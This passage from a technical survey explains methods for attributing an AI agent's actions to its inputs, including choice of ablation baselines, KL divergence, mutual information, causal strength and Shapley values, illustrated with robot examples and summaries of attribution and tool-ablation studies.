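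Sridhar and colleagues propose a correction that takes less computation than retraining and leaves the model unchanged. They replace z, the list of scores that the model gives to its possible outputs, with Wz + b. They choose the numbers in W and b so that predictions from incomplete inputs match the model's predictions from complete ones as closely as possible. They tested this on medical images, tables, and medical exam questions answered by the language model Llama-3.1-8B. It consistently reduced missingness bias and often matched or beat retraining. For m possible outputs, the full correction has m² + m adjustable numbers, which is 6 for a robot that either brakes or drives on but about 10 billion for a language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens. Influence scores computed with the correction also describe the policy and the correction together.

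Realistic replacements need no change to the model. An investigator can take text from other examples or have a second model write something that fits. But the replacement adds information of its own. If a tool reported that a parcel was late, a natural substitute is a report that it arrived on time. The score then measures the effect of being told "late" instead of "on time", rather than the effect of knowing the parcel's status at all.

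In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) tested whether baselines for image classifiers can remove information while keeping the image similar to those the classifier was trained on. None of the existing baselines they tested did both, including replacing the removed parts with output from a generative model. The classifiers often still predicted a class with confidence when the baseline replaced the entire image. Picard and colleagues then generated a baseline for each model by searching for images that leave its last internal layer inactive. This improved the trade-off but requires access to the model's internals.

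### How far rankings change with the baseline

The choice of baseline can reverse the order of the inputs as well as rescale their scores, even in the simplest models. Suppose an output is 0.1 × x₁ + 0.5 × x₂, with x₁ = 10 and x₂ = 1. Setting each input to zero changes the output by 1.0 and 0.5, so x₁ ranks first. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to each changes the output by 0.05 and 0.25 on average, so x₂ ranks first. Picard and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the explanation methods that score best on a standard deletion test are those that account for an input's size when the baseline is zero, and those that consider only the slope when the baseline is added noise. They also found that the ranking of more than 15 explanation methods on an image classifier changed with the baseline.

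Basu and Chakraborty ran the most direct test on language models, using seven models with up to 8 billion parameters and four text-classification tasks. For each text, an explanation method picked the 20% of tokens it rated most important. They kept these tokens, removed the rest, and measured how much of the model's original prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size. The win rate is the share of random sets that the chosen tokens beat, and chance would produce 50%. They ran the whole test twice, once deleting the other tokens and once replacing them with tokens from other texts.

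The largest disagreement concerned a Llama 3.2 model judging whether one sentence follows from another. Its attention scores, which track how strongly the model links tokens, had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but 42.6%, worse than chance, under replacement. In 5 of 28 comparisons, switching between the two methods moved the win rate across 55%, the level above which Basu and Chakraborty count it as positive evidence. Most differences were much smaller, with a median of 1.7 points in either direction on short texts. Deletion tended to give higher win rates on short texts, while replacement usually did on long film reviews, perhaps because deleting most of a long review leaves very little normal text. No fixed adjustment can therefore convert deletion results into replacement results, or the reverse.

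Some changes of baseline matter less. *Jacobian Scopes* reports a benchmark that replaced tokens with zeros in one version and with padding tokens in another. On the Llama and Qwen models, the paper's method ranked the same against its competitors in both versions. Both replacements are meaningless filler, though, so this result doesn't show whether realistic text would have given the same ranking.

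These tests rank explanation methods, whereas Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents via Likelihood-Guided Tool-Space Optimization*, rank the inputs themselves, in this case the outputs of tools. In one task, a language model must calculate how much a bill exceeds a prepayment. A document search finds the price, another tool gives the exchange rate, and a calculator uses both to get 971.86. The model subtracts the prepayment of 960 and answers 11.86. To score the document search, they remove it and run the remaining tools again. The calculator now lacks a price and prints an error message, and the average log-probability per token of the answer falls from −0.13 to −2.69. Part of that fall comes from losing the calculator's result and seeing an error in its place.

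They also tried deleting only the search result and leaving the calculator's 971.86 in the prompt. Over 80 requests of this type, the search tool's average score was 1.21 when the tools were run again and 0.87 when only the line was deleted. A sensor tool's score in another task fell from 1.86 to 0.55, because later outputs still contained its information. Running the tools again shows what would happen if the tool had never existed, while deleting the line shows what the model gained from reading that line when it answered. The difference hardly mattered for choosing which tools to keep, since the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.91 and the top four tools were the same in all ten types of task.

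The choice of baseline matters more for single actions than for averages. In the request about the bill, a summary tool had contributed only a line saying that it found no readable figures. Removing that line scored 1.05, compared with 2.64 for removing the document search. In three similar requests, the same tool scored between −0.10 and 0.04. The model's probability in the bill request depended on the line being there, but hardly on the information in it.

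### What a removed tool had shown the agent

A tool often performs a task for an agent and also gives it information, so removing the tool takes away both. *What Does Tool Ablation Measure?* (Khoeurn, Kim and colleagues, 2026) separates the two effects in an agent that answers questions by querying databases. The agent sees a vocabulary of business terms, but not the names of the tables and columns. One of its tools, the translator, turns a request in business terms into SQL. The prompt forbids looking up these names in the database's catalogue, so the agent can see them only in the translator's output.

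The usual *ablation* removes the tool and records the drop in the share of tasks that the agent solves. Khoeurn and colleagues added a read-only substitute, a lookup tool that returns the actual table and column behind each business term but writes no queries. If A is the success rate of the full agent, C the rate with the translator removed, and S the rate with the lookup in its place, then

A − C = (A − S) + (S − C)

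The term A − S is the contribution of the translator's operation when the agent has the same information either way, and S − C is the effect of restoring the information alone.

Khoeurn and colleagues used 332 tasks from a public benchmark, 135 on the database system SQLite and 197 on BigQuery. They tested six conditions: the full agent, the full agent with an added catalogue tool, the agent without the translator, and the agent with each of three substitutes for the translator. The substitutes were the lookup, a tool that described every column of a table, and a prompt that contained the whole database structure. They tested Gemini 3.1 Pro in all six conditions and Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3.5-9B in four, with the 9B model on SQLite only. They ran every condition three times. In a further test on SQLite, they replaced all the table and column names with meaningless codes.

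| Model and database | Success with translator (A) | With lookup (S) | With neither (C) | A − C | A − S | S − C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite | 80.0% | 88.4% | 76.8% | +3.2 | −8.4 | +11.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, BigQuery | 64.8% | 83.1% | 58.2% | +6.6 | −18.3 | +24.9 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite | 59.5% | 64.2% | 51.6% | +7.9 | −4.7 | +12.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, BigQuery | 45.0% | 57.9% | 9.6% | +35.4 | −12.9 | +48.2 |
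| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite | 15.6% | 20.7% | 16.8% | −1.2 | −5.2 | +4.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, SQLite with codes | 79.0% | 87.4% | 22.2% | +56.8 | −8.4 | +65.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B, SQLite with codes | 47.4% | 60.7% | 14.8% | +32.6 | −13.3 | +45.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, SQLite with codes | 10.4% | 17.8% | 6.2% | +4.2 | −7.4 | +11.6 |

For Gemini on BigQuery, removing the translator lowered performance by 6.6 percentage points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). This difference combines two large, opposing effects. The translator's operation lowered performance by 18.3 points, while the names it revealed raised it by 24.9, so the net figure alone understates the tool's influence. The lookup outperformed the translator in all eight settings, significantly in six.

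The rows with coded names show how much the ablation effect depends on what "nothing" means as a baseline. In the original databases, the agent without the translator could often guess the real names because they resemble the business terms. It could not guess the codes, and Gemini's success rate without the translator fell from 76.8% to 22.2%. The ablation effect rose from 3.2 to 56.8 points, although the translator's operation contributed −8.4 points in both cases.

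The split is meaningful only if the lookup shows the agent what the translator would have shown it. Khoeurn and colleagues checked this in the logs. With Gemini on SQLite, the agent saw an average of 19.7 actual column names per task under either condition. These included 90% of the columns it needed with the translator and 92% with the lookup. On BigQuery, the translator sometimes left out names that the lookup would have supplied. Excluding those runs reduced the translator's disadvantage from 16.1 to 13.3 points on the tasks where they could check, so missing information explains only a small part of the disadvantage.

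More often, the agent called the translator successfully but then wrote the final query by hand anyway. This happened in 25.7 of the 41.7 BigQuery tasks per run that Gemini solved with the lookup but not with the translator. Another 11 failures followed requests for a quantity that the translator could not compute. The negative effect is therefore specific to this translator in this agent, and a better translator might help. The study covers one agent and one family of benchmarks, and its conditions also differ in their prompts. With shorter prompts, however, the translator's disadvantage on SQLite grew from 8.4 to 12.3 points.

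Khoeurn and colleagues measured success on whole tasks, each of which involves several actions, so we can't tell from their figures why the agent wrote any particular query. But the formula is simple arithmetic and holds for any quantity, including the probability of one action. Suppose an agent issues a refund with probability 0.60 after reading the output of an order-lookup tool, and with probability 0.55 if an investigator deletes that output. The tool's influence appears to be 0.05. If replacing the output with a plain note containing the same order details raises the probability to 0.80, then 0.05 = −0.20 + 0.25. The details made the refund much more likely (+0.25), while something about the way the tool presented them made it less likely (−0.20). Deletion alone would not have revealed either effect.

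## KL divergence and other information measures of influence

Once an investigator has chosen a baseline, there are two action distributions to compare. One, P, holds the agent's action probabilities with the actual input, and the other, Q, holds its probabilities with the replacement. Subtracting probabilities compares the two for a single action. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or *KL divergence*, compares them for all actions together:

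KL(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) · log₂[P(a) / Q(a)]

For each action, the formula takes the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under P to its probability under the other distribution. It then averages these logarithms, weighting each action by its probability under P. Base-2 logarithms give the result in bits. The divergence is zero if the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### Log ratios and their average

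When the robot's obstacle sensor is on, the robot brakes with probability 0.9, and replacing the reading with a random draw lowers this to 0.5. The divergence is

0.9 × log₂(0.9 / 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 / 0.5) = 0.763 − 0.232 = 0.531 bits

The log ratio for the robot's action is +0.85 bits if it brakes, because the reading made braking 1.8 times as likely, and −2.32 bits if it drives on, because the reading made driving on a fifth as likely. The log ratio for the action taken is a *leave-one-out score* on a logarithmic scale, since only one input has changed.

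The KL divergence is 0.531 bits in both cases. It averages over every action the robot might have taken, so it cannot show whether the reading favoured the one it took. Someone investigating why the robot drove into an obstacle needs the log ratio, which is negative here because the robot drove on despite the sensor reading.

With more than two actions, the divergence can even be large when the input had no effect on the action being explained. Suppose an agent issues a refund with probability 0.5 whether or not it has read a document. Reading the document raises the probability of rejecting the claim from 0.1 to 0.4 and lowers the probability of asking a colleague from 0.4 to 0.1. The log ratio for the refund is 0, but the divergence is 0.6 bits. SARFA, a method for explaining moves in games, uses a KL divergence over the other actions as a penalty.

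The divergence also responds to changes that do not show in the agent's behaviour. *ProvenAI* (2026) defines a document's influence on a language model's answer as the KL divergence between the output distributions with and without the document. In practice it estimates this from changes in the answer's wording and citations. If the model nearly always picks its most likely output, a changed answer implies that the distribution shifted, but the distribution can also shift without changing the answer. For example, if removing a document lowers the probability of a refund from 0.95 to 0.55, an agent that always takes the most likely action still issues the refund, although the divergence is 0.59 bits. *ProvenAI* therefore warns against reading a low estimate as proof that the document had no effect.

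### Order and infinite values

Swapping the two distributions changes the result. KL(Q‖P) weights each action by its probability without the input. It is 0.737 bits for the sensor because driving on, the action whose probability the reading changed most in relative terms, has weight 0.5 instead of 0.1. KL(P‖Q) weights each action by its probability with the input, so it suits explaining an action that the agent took with the input present.

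The order of P and Q matters most for deterministic policies. Suppose a robot always brakes when its sensor is on and never when it is off. If the sensor is on and the baseline is fixed at "off", the divergence is infinite in either order, because the robot brakes with probability 1 in one case and 0 in the other. Replacing the reading with a random draw that is on half the time gives a braking probability of 0.5, so KL(P‖Q) is 1 bit, while KL(Q‖P) is infinite. KL(P‖Q) stays finite because the draw sometimes reproduces the actual reading. If it does so with probability p, then Q(a) is at least p · P(a) for every action a, so KL(P‖Q) cannot exceed log₂(1/p).

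*IHDec* (2026) measures how much each role in a conversation influences a language model. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of KL divergence, partly because KL divergence can be infinite. The Jensen–Shannon divergence takes the midpoint M of the two distributions and averages KL(P‖M) and KL(Q‖M). It never exceeds 1 bit, and is 0.147 bits for the robot's sensor. It is also symmetric, which *IHDec* describes as appropriate because neither distribution is the natural reference. That argument is weaker for a recorded action, because the agent did receive the input, which makes the distribution given that input a more natural reference.

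*ProvenAI* and *IHDec* both remove text and measure how the model's output distribution changes. *ProvenAI* describes removing a document as an intervention, while *IHDec* treats the pattern in its scores as an association. The removal does cause the measured change, but separate evidence is needed to support further claims, such as that a role's low score explains why the model disobeyed that role.

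### Mutual information

Averaging KL divergences over all the values of an input gives its *mutual information* with the action:

I(X; A) = Σₓ P(x) · KL(P(a | x) ‖ P(a))

Here P(a) is the action's overall probability, and P(a | x) is its probability among steps where the input is x. The robot's sensor has a divergence of 0.531 bits for either reading, so its mutual information with the action is also 0.531 bits. Equivalently, learning the sensor reading reduces an observer's uncertainty about whether the robot will brake from 1 bit to 0.469 bits.

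The observed probability of braking is 0.74 with the lamp on and 0.26 with it off. Comparing these with 0.5 in the same calculation gives 0.173 bits, although the policy never reads the lamp. Mutual information therefore has the same weakness as the observed probabilities it comes from. It is also symmetric, so the lamp and the braking each carry 0.173 bits about the other.

Anyone who can run the policy can calculate the same average by intervening on the input. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues did this in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018), for groups of agents playing simple computer games, where one agent's action is an input to another. They replaced the first agent's action with alternatives it might have chosen and averaged the second agent's resulting action distributions. They measured the first agent's influence at each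 moment as the KL divergence between the second agent's actual action distribution and this average. The expected value of this influence is the mutual information between the two agents' actions.

Jaques and colleagues used this number as a reward in training. In a game in which agents collect apples, one influential agent learned to move only when pursuing an apple. When it moved towards an apple that another agent could not see, the movement revealed the apple and changed the other agent's likely action. Groups trained with the influence reward collected significantly more in both games tested. The results were similar with measures other than KL divergence. But the reward measures only the size of the influence, and Jaques and colleagues acknowledge that an agent might also influence another in an uncooperative way.

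These averages also depend on which distribution is used as the one "without" the input. *A space of goals* (Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues, 2021) compares several measures of how much information an agent uses about its whole state when it chooses an action. Each is a KL divergence from some default distribution over actions. For example, suppose an agent can move in four directions, but its goal always lies to the north or east, and it moves north half the time and east half the time. When it moves north with certainty, the divergence is 2 bits from a uniform default over the four directions, but only 1 bit from the agent's average behaviour. Archer and colleagues prefer a default that reflects how the agent behaves, because with a uniform default, ruling out south and west counts as new information in every state.

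Estimates from few runs tend to be too high. *The Trace Is the State* (2026) measures how much one language-model agent influences another by inserting alternative actions at the same point in the history and recording what follows. Its formulas for sampling error imply that, with two possible outcomes and four alternatives tried ten times each, the estimated mutual information averages about 0.05 bits even if the alternatives don't affect the outcome.

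Measured influence also depends on whether we compare the text of responses or their outcomes. If the second agent always gives the same response to the same text, the mutual information between the inserted action and its response equals the uncertainty, or *entropy*, of the response. If four equally likely actions then produce four different wordings of the same refund, they have 2 bits of influence on the text but none on whether the customer receives a refund. *The Trace Is the State* shows that when a reward depends only on the final response, the influence on the reward cannot exceed the influence on the response.

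### Cutting one arrow

Mutual information wrongly assigned 0.173 bits to the lamp. *Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) proposes a measure of *causal strength* that avoids this error. The measure starts from a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to the variables it directly affects. In the robot's graph, arrows run from the obstacle to the sensor and the lamp, and from these two inputs to the action.

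They treat each arrow as a wire that carries a signal. To measure the strength of the arrow from the sensor to the action, one cuts the wire and feeds the open end with readings drawn independently from the sensor's usual distribution. The lamp's wire stays intact. After the cut, the probability of an action depends only on the lamp's value y:

P_cut(a | y) = Σₓ′ π(a | x′, y) · P(x′)

The causal strength is the average KL divergence between the policy before and after the cut:

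C(X → A) = Σₓ,ᵧ P(x, y) · KL(π(a | x, y) ‖ P_cut(a | y))

The replacement readings must be independent of the lamp, because someone who cuts the wire can see only the signals on that wire. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues compare the cut to redistributing a vaccine. Older people may request the vaccine more often and benefit from it less. Cutting the arrow from vaccination to infection is like giving the same number of doses to randomly chosen people, regardless of age or wishes.

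The formula for P_cut is again the unconditional average. For the robot, cutting the sensor's wire makes the probability of braking 0.5 in all four states. The divergence between the original probability, 0.9 or 0.1, and 0.5 is 0.531 bits in every state, so the sensor's causal strength is 0.531 bits. Cutting the lamp's wire doesn't change the probability of braking, so the lamp's strength is zero.

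*Conditional mutual information* holds the other input fixed. For the sensor, it measures how much an observer who already knows the lamp's state learns about braking from the sensor. It uses the same formula as causal strength, except that P(a | y), the observed probability given the lamp, replaces P_cut(a | y). The lamp correctly gets zero, but the sensor gets only 0.358 bits, because the observer already knows part of this from the lamp. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the measure falls short of causal strength by the average divergence between P(a | y) and P_cut(a | y), which here is 0.173 bits, the same as the lamp's mutual information with braking.

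The shortfall grows as the inputs become more alike:

| How often lamp and sensor agree | Lamp: mutual information | Sensor: conditional mutual information | Sensor: causal strength | Lamp: causal strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (independent) | 0 | 0.531 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 80% | 0.173 | 0.358 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.416 | 0.115 | 0.531 | 0 |
| 100% (copies) | 0.531 | 0 | 0.531 | 0 |

The policy is the same in every row, and only causal strength stays constant.

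Calculating the strength in the last row requires knowing what the robot would do if the lamp and sensor disagreed. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues assume this is known, but an investigator cannot learn it from a log and would have to run the policy on inputs it may never have received.

They justify the measure with five postulates. One is that if an input is the action's only cause, the strength of its influence should equal the mutual information between the two. Another is that the strength should depend only on how the action responds to its direct causes and on how those causes vary together, so it doesn't matter how the lamp and sensor came to agree. A third is that the strength should be at least the conditional mutual information. They do not claim that every reasonable measure must satisfy all five, since the right measure may depend on its purpose. In their survey *Causal Machine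 Learning*, Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022) define causal influence with this measure and discuss it for both the inputs of a model and the actions of one agent on another.

### Inputs that matter only in combination

*Exclusive-or* is a rule that outputs 1 when two binary inputs differ and 0 when they match. Suppose a warehouse robot turns exactly when its two control signals differ, and each signal is independently on half the time. Observing one signal or setting it by hand leaves the probability of turning at 0.5 while the other signal varies, as with the driver who responded to both a position signal and a tail light. Each signal therefore has zero mutual information with turning.

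Cutting one wire does reveal the influence. When both signals are intact, together they determine the robot's action. When one is replaced by a random value, the robot turns with probability 0.5 whatever the other signal is. The divergence between these two action distributions is log₂(1 / 0.5) = 1 bit in every state, so each signal has a strength of 1 bit. The calculation detects the influence because it compares the distributions within each state before averaging.

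*Effective information*, which *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) uses to draw causal graphs, has this limitation when computed for one input at a time. It is the mutual information between a cause and an effect when an experimenter sets the cause at random, with all values equally likely. It correctly gives zero for the robot's lamp, but it also gives zero for each of the turning robot's signals. Detecting their influence requires varying both signals together.

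The causal strengths of individual signals do not add up to their joint strength. Cutting both of the turning robot's wires also makes the probability of turning 0.5, so the two signals together have a strength of 1 bit, not 2. The joint strength can also exceed the sum. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues give the example of a message sent as several identical copies, which the receiver decodes by majority vote. Suppose a robot receives three copies of an obstacle signal that is on half the time, each over its own wire, and brakes when at least two are on. Cutting one wire has no effect because the other two outvote it, so each copy has zero strength on its own. Any two copies together have a strength of 0.415 bits, and all three have a strength of 1 bit.

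An input can have strong influence even if the action never varies in the log. If the turning robot's two signals are always equal, it never turns, so neither signal has any conditional or unconditional mutual information with its action. But cutting either wire would make the robot turn half the time, so each signal still has a strength of 1 bit. The robot goes straight because the signals match, but there is no evidence of that in a log where it never turns.

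### Influence in one situation

Causal strength is an average over situations, so, like other global scores, it understates the influence of inputs that are rarely active. If the robot stops exactly when the emergency-stop signal is on, and the signal is on in one step out of 10,000, its causal strength is only 0.0015 bits. The divergence is log₂(1 / 0.0001), or about 13.3 bits, on the step when the signal is on, and about 0.00014 bits on each of the others.

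Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues considered measuring potential influence instead, by choosing the input distribution that maximizes the mutual information. This would give the emergency stop 1 bit. They decided against this measure because the effects of rare inputs are hard to estimate from limited data. This is less of a problem when an investigator can run the policy with the signal on.

Schamberg and Coleman (2018), in *Measuring Sample Path Causal Influences with Relative Entropy*, distinguish three questions that such measures might answer:

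- Does dieting affect body weight? This concerns the average influence of one variable on another, and mutual information and causal strength are answers of this kind.
- Did eating salad cause me to lose weight? This concerns one value of the input and one outcome.
- Which diets are most informative about weight loss? This concerns the effect of one value of the input on the probabilities of all outcomes.

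A log ratio for the action taken is one attempt to measure an input's influence on a single outcome. Schamberg and Coleman find such ratios difficult to interpret because they can be negative. For an agent's action, though, a negative value clearly means that the input made the action less likely. A more serious difficulty is that nobody can observe what would have happened on the same occasion with a different input. Suppose the robot's policy brakes with probability 0.9 when its sensor is on and 0.1 when it is off, and the robot brakes with the sensor on. The chance that it would have braked on that occasion with the sensor off could be anything from 0 to 1 in 9, depending on how the policy turns random numbers into actions.

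Schamberg and Coleman therefore choose the third question. They use the KL divergence between two predictions of the next outcome, one from the full history and one from the history without the variable of interest. They calculate it for the history that occurred, which they call a *sample path*. They chose this over the reduction in uncertainty because a value can change what is likely without making the outcome more certain. For instance, when the robot's sensor switches from off to on, braking goes from unlikely to likely, but the uncertainty is 0.469 bits in both cases.

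The prediction without the variable is an average conditional on the other inputs, rather than the result of a cut. For the robot, the sensor's influence is 0.116 bits when the lamp is also on, because an observer would already expect braking with probability 0.74. It rises to 1.324 bits when the lamp is off, because the observer would then find braking surprising. The divergence after a cut is 0.531 bits in both states. The sample-path scores average to the conditional mutual information, 0.358 bits, so they measure how much the sensor reading changes an informed observer's prediction, not how much the policy depends on the reading.

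The difference can be large when agents react to each other. Schamberg and Coleman discuss an example in which two processes copy each other's previous value with occasional errors. These could be two robots that each show the red or green light the other showed one step earlier, with an error rate of 1%. A robot's own light from two steps earlier then predicts its next light well, because the other robot has usually copied it in between. The sample-path influence of the other robot's light is 0.004 bits when it matches that earlier light and 5.5 bits when it doesn't. The average is only 0.06 bits, but the causal strength is 0.92 bits, because each robot copies only the other's light. Schamberg and Coleman regard the choice between these perspectives as philosophical and think it depends on the problem. Causal strength is the better measure of which input a policy uses.

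Seitzer, Schölkopf and Martius (2021), in *Causal Influence Detection for Improving Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning*, also measure influence in one situation, but they measure the influence of an agent's action on the world. They consider a robot arm that can move an object only when it is close enough to touch it. For a given state s, they imagine the arm taking random actions and calculate the average of

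KL(P(next position | s, a) ‖ P(next position | s))

over those actions. If the object would end up in the same place whatever the arm did, the result is zero. Because they draw the actions at random without regard to the state, nothing else can create an association between action and outcome. They prove that averaging this measure over all states gives the causal strength of the arrow from the action to the object.

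Seitzer and colleagues tested the measure in a simulation where an arm picks up objects. They trained a neural network to predict the object's movement and estimated the measure from 64 random actions per state. They then checked the results against a geometric calculation of whether the object was within reach. The measure ranked a state with influence above one without it 97% of the time, compared with 79% for checking whether the arm was touching the object and 46%, about as good as guessing, for a method that used a neural network's attention weights. When they rewarded an arm only for having influence, it learned within 2,000 attempts to grasp an object, lift it and hold it in the air.

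These estimates depend on how well the network has learned the environment. *Training Controllable World Models via Action Influence Maximization* (2026) proves that, on average, errors in the learned model can only lower a closely related estimate. A low score may therefore reflect a poor model rather than a lack of influence.

The measure shows whether the arm could have moved the object, regardless of whether its actual action did. An arm that moves away from a nearby object still gets a high score because it could have pushed the object instead. We can apply the same idea to one of an agent's inputs by keeping all other inputs at their actual values and averaging the divergence over the possible values of that input. The average likewise shows whether the input could have changed the action in this situation, while the divergence for its actual value shows how much that value changed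 the action probabilities.

### Two signal colours in a maze

Suau (2025), in *Breaking Habits*, used KL divergence to test whether trained agents still used an input after they had learned a routine that made it unnecessary. In one simulated maze, an agent sees a green or purple signal only at the start and has to reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. It earns 1 point for the right goal, and loses 1 for the wrong one and 0.01 for every step. The agent's input includes its last 30 observations, so the signal remains available to it throughout the maze.

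If an agent always takes one route after a green signal and a separate route after a purple one, it no longer needs to remember the colour, because its location reveals which signal it saw. The agent's own behaviour has made two of its inputs carry the same information about the signal. Suau quantifies this effect in a simpler task, in which an agent must collect a key before opening a door at the other end of a corridor. An agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the times it reaches the door, compared with 99.9% for an agent that chooses the best action 90% of the time.

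Suau tested the maze agents by running each agent's policy twice on the observations it had received, once unchanged and once with the signal flipped to the other colour. He calculated the KL divergence between the two action distributions and averaged it over 100 runs for each cell of the maze. He repeated this after 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 training steps.

He trained one agent by reinforcing each action according to the total reward expected to follow it, and another by using the *advantage*, which is that expected reward minus the average for the situation. After 100,000 steps, the agent trained on total reward largely ignored the signal except at the start. The agent trained on the advantage responded to it throughout the maze and kept taking varied routes.

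Suau then put ice in the middle of the maze, which made the agents slip between the upper and lower cells. An agent could now end up on the green route after a purple signal. The agents trained on total reward performed poorly, while those trained on the advantage still did well. The low divergence had correctly indicated that the first group no longer relied on the signal. Suau did not design these experiments to represent complex tasks, and he draws no conclusions about such tasks.

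A log of the routine agent's runs could not have supplied this evidence, because the location and the signal always match in those runs. Flipping the signal creates a mismatch. This unusual input is useful here because the ice causes the same mismatch in the maze itself. For a single recorded action, it would be enough to run the policy twice on the observations from that step, but the KL divergence would still not show which of the two colours made the action more likely.

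## Shapley values for inputs that act together

Removing inputs one at a time can miss every input that led to an action. In the road-sign example of Beechey and colleagues, agent B turns right if it sees either the direction "right" or the distance "10 miles". Covering only one of them changes nothing, so both inputs have a leave-one-out score of zero, but covering the whole sign lowers the probability of turning right from 1 to 0.5.

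Starting from a blank sign and revealing one input at a time gives too much credit instead. Either input alone raises the probability by 0.5, so the two scores add up to 1, twice the effect of the whole sign. The *Shapley value* averages an input's contribution over all the orders in which the inputs could be revealed. It requires the probability of turning right for every combination of visible inputs:

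| Agent | Both visible | Direction only | Distance only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

Two inputs have two possible orders. For agent B, the direction adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, (0.5 + 0) / 2 = 0.25. The same holds for the distance. For agent A, which follows only the direction, the direction adds 0.5 in either order and the distance never adds anything, so their values are 0.5 and 0. For each agent, the two values add up to 0.5, the effect of the whole sign.

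### The formula and its axioms

Lloyd Shapley devised this value in the early 1950s to divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. For an agent's action, the inputs take the place of the people and the action's probability takes the place of the proceeds. Let N be the set of all n inputs, and let v(C) be the probability of the action when the agent knows only the inputs in the set C. The Shapley value of input i is then

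φᵢ = Σ_C [ |C|! · (n − |C| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(C ∪ {i}) − v(C) ]

where the sum runs over every set C that doesn't contain i, and |C| is the number of inputs in C. The fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly the inputs in C come before i. With three inputs, for instance, it is ⅓ when C is empty, ⅙ for each of the two single inputs, and ⅓ for the pair.

Beechey and colleagues illustrate the formula with a parliament of 100 members, in which two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2. A bill needs a simple majority, so any two parties can pass it together. Whichever party joins second creates the majority, and each party is second in a third of the orders. All three therefore have a Shapley value of ⅓, despite their different sizes. If all three vote in favour, removing any one of them doesn't change the result, so their leave-one-out scores are all zero.

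The usual argument for Shapley values is that they alone satisfy four axioms. Applied to an action's probability, these are:

- **Efficiency:** The scores add up to v(N) − v(∅), the difference between knowing all the inputs and knowing none.
- **Linearity:** If an agent follows one policy with probability α and another policy otherwise, each input's score is the correspondingly weighted average of its scores for the two policies.
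- **Symmetry:** Two inputs get the same score if they add the same amount to every set that contains neither of them.
- **Nullity:** An input that adds nothing to any set gets a score of zero.

Only one set of scores can satisfy all four, and we can see why by splitting v into the effects of single inputs and the extra effects of combinations. For agent B, each input alone has an effect of 0.5, and the pair has an extra effect of −0.5 because the two inputs have a combined effect of 0.5, not 1. Linearity allows us to divide up each of these effects separately. Nullity then limits the credit to the inputs involved, symmetry splits it equally between them, and efficiency fixes the total. Each input gets 0.5 for its own effect and −0.25 for its half of the pair's extra effect, for a total of 0.25.

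Nullity does not follow from the other three axioms, contrary to what Beechey and colleagues say. Dividing the total equally among all inputs satisfies efficiency, linearity and symmetry, but it would give agent A's unused distance a score of 0.25.

The equal split also hides how the inputs interact. The warehouse robot turns exactly when its two control signals differ. Knowing one signal leaves the probability of turning at 0.5, and knowing both raises it to 1. Each signal has a Shapley value of 0.25, the same as each of agent B's two inputs. But removing one of the robot's signals lowers the probability to 0.5, while removing one of agent B's inputs has no effect. Someone who wants to prevent the action needs to know which case applies, and the leave-one-out scores show this.

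### Action probabilities when inputs are missing

The table for agents A and B lists what each agent does when part of the sign is covered, but for most policies the investigator has to define v(C) for every incomplete set of inputs.

Beechey and colleagues consider training a new policy for each set of inputs, but they note that training may never converge when important inputs are missing. Even if it does, the new policy solves a different problem and may have little in common with the original agent, especially if that agent acted suboptimally or didn't learn from rewards. They also consider a placeholder that marks an input as unknown, but an agent that never saw the placeholder in training won't have learned to treat it as unknown. Both approaches would require changing the training or the environment, whereas they want to explain an agent as it is.

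They instead use the conditional average of the policy's own action probabilities over the states that the agent visits:

v(C) = E[π(S, a) | S_C = s_C]

Each state counts in proportion to how often the agent visits it. Of all rules that use only the inputs in C, this average has the smallest mean squared difference from the original policy's probability for the action.

Suppose the vehicle in the road-sign example visits two junctions equally often. One sign shows "right" and 10 miles, and the other shows "left" and 2 miles. Under this definition, the direction and the distance each get 0.25, because either input is enough to identify the junction and therefore the action. This is the right answer for agent B, but agent A would get the same scores, because the two agents behave identically when they see the whole sign and the average uses no other information about them.

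Drawing the missing inputs independently of the visible ones would give the right scores for agent A. Half of the signs that show 10 miles would then read "left", and agent A would turn left at those. Its probability of turning right given only the distance would be 0.5, so the direction would score 0.5 and the distance 0. Scoring agent B this way would require knowing what it does when the direction and the distance contradict each other. Beechey and colleagues avoid such combinations because they may not correspond to any valid state.

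Conditional averages work well for finding which inputs carry the information behind an action. In one test, an agent played Minesweeper on a 4 × 4 board with two hidden mines. Each of the 16 squares was an input, and the game had about 175,000 states, close to the limit for exact calculation. When the agent had just opened a square whose number was the only clue that settled where the second mine was, that square received the highest score for the agent's next move.

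### Scores for the sensor and the lamp

The braking robot has an obstacle sensor, which it uses, and a warning lamp, which it doesn't. Both are on, and the robot brakes with probability 0.9, compared with 0.5 on average. The two ways of averaging, whose merits are in dispute, differ only in the probability they give when the lamp is the one known input:

| Known inputs | Conditional average | Unconditional average |
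|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Sensor on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Lamp on | 0.74 | 0.5 |
| Both on | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| **Sensor's Shapley value** | **0.28** | **0.40** |
| **Lamp's Shapley value** | **0.12** | **0** |

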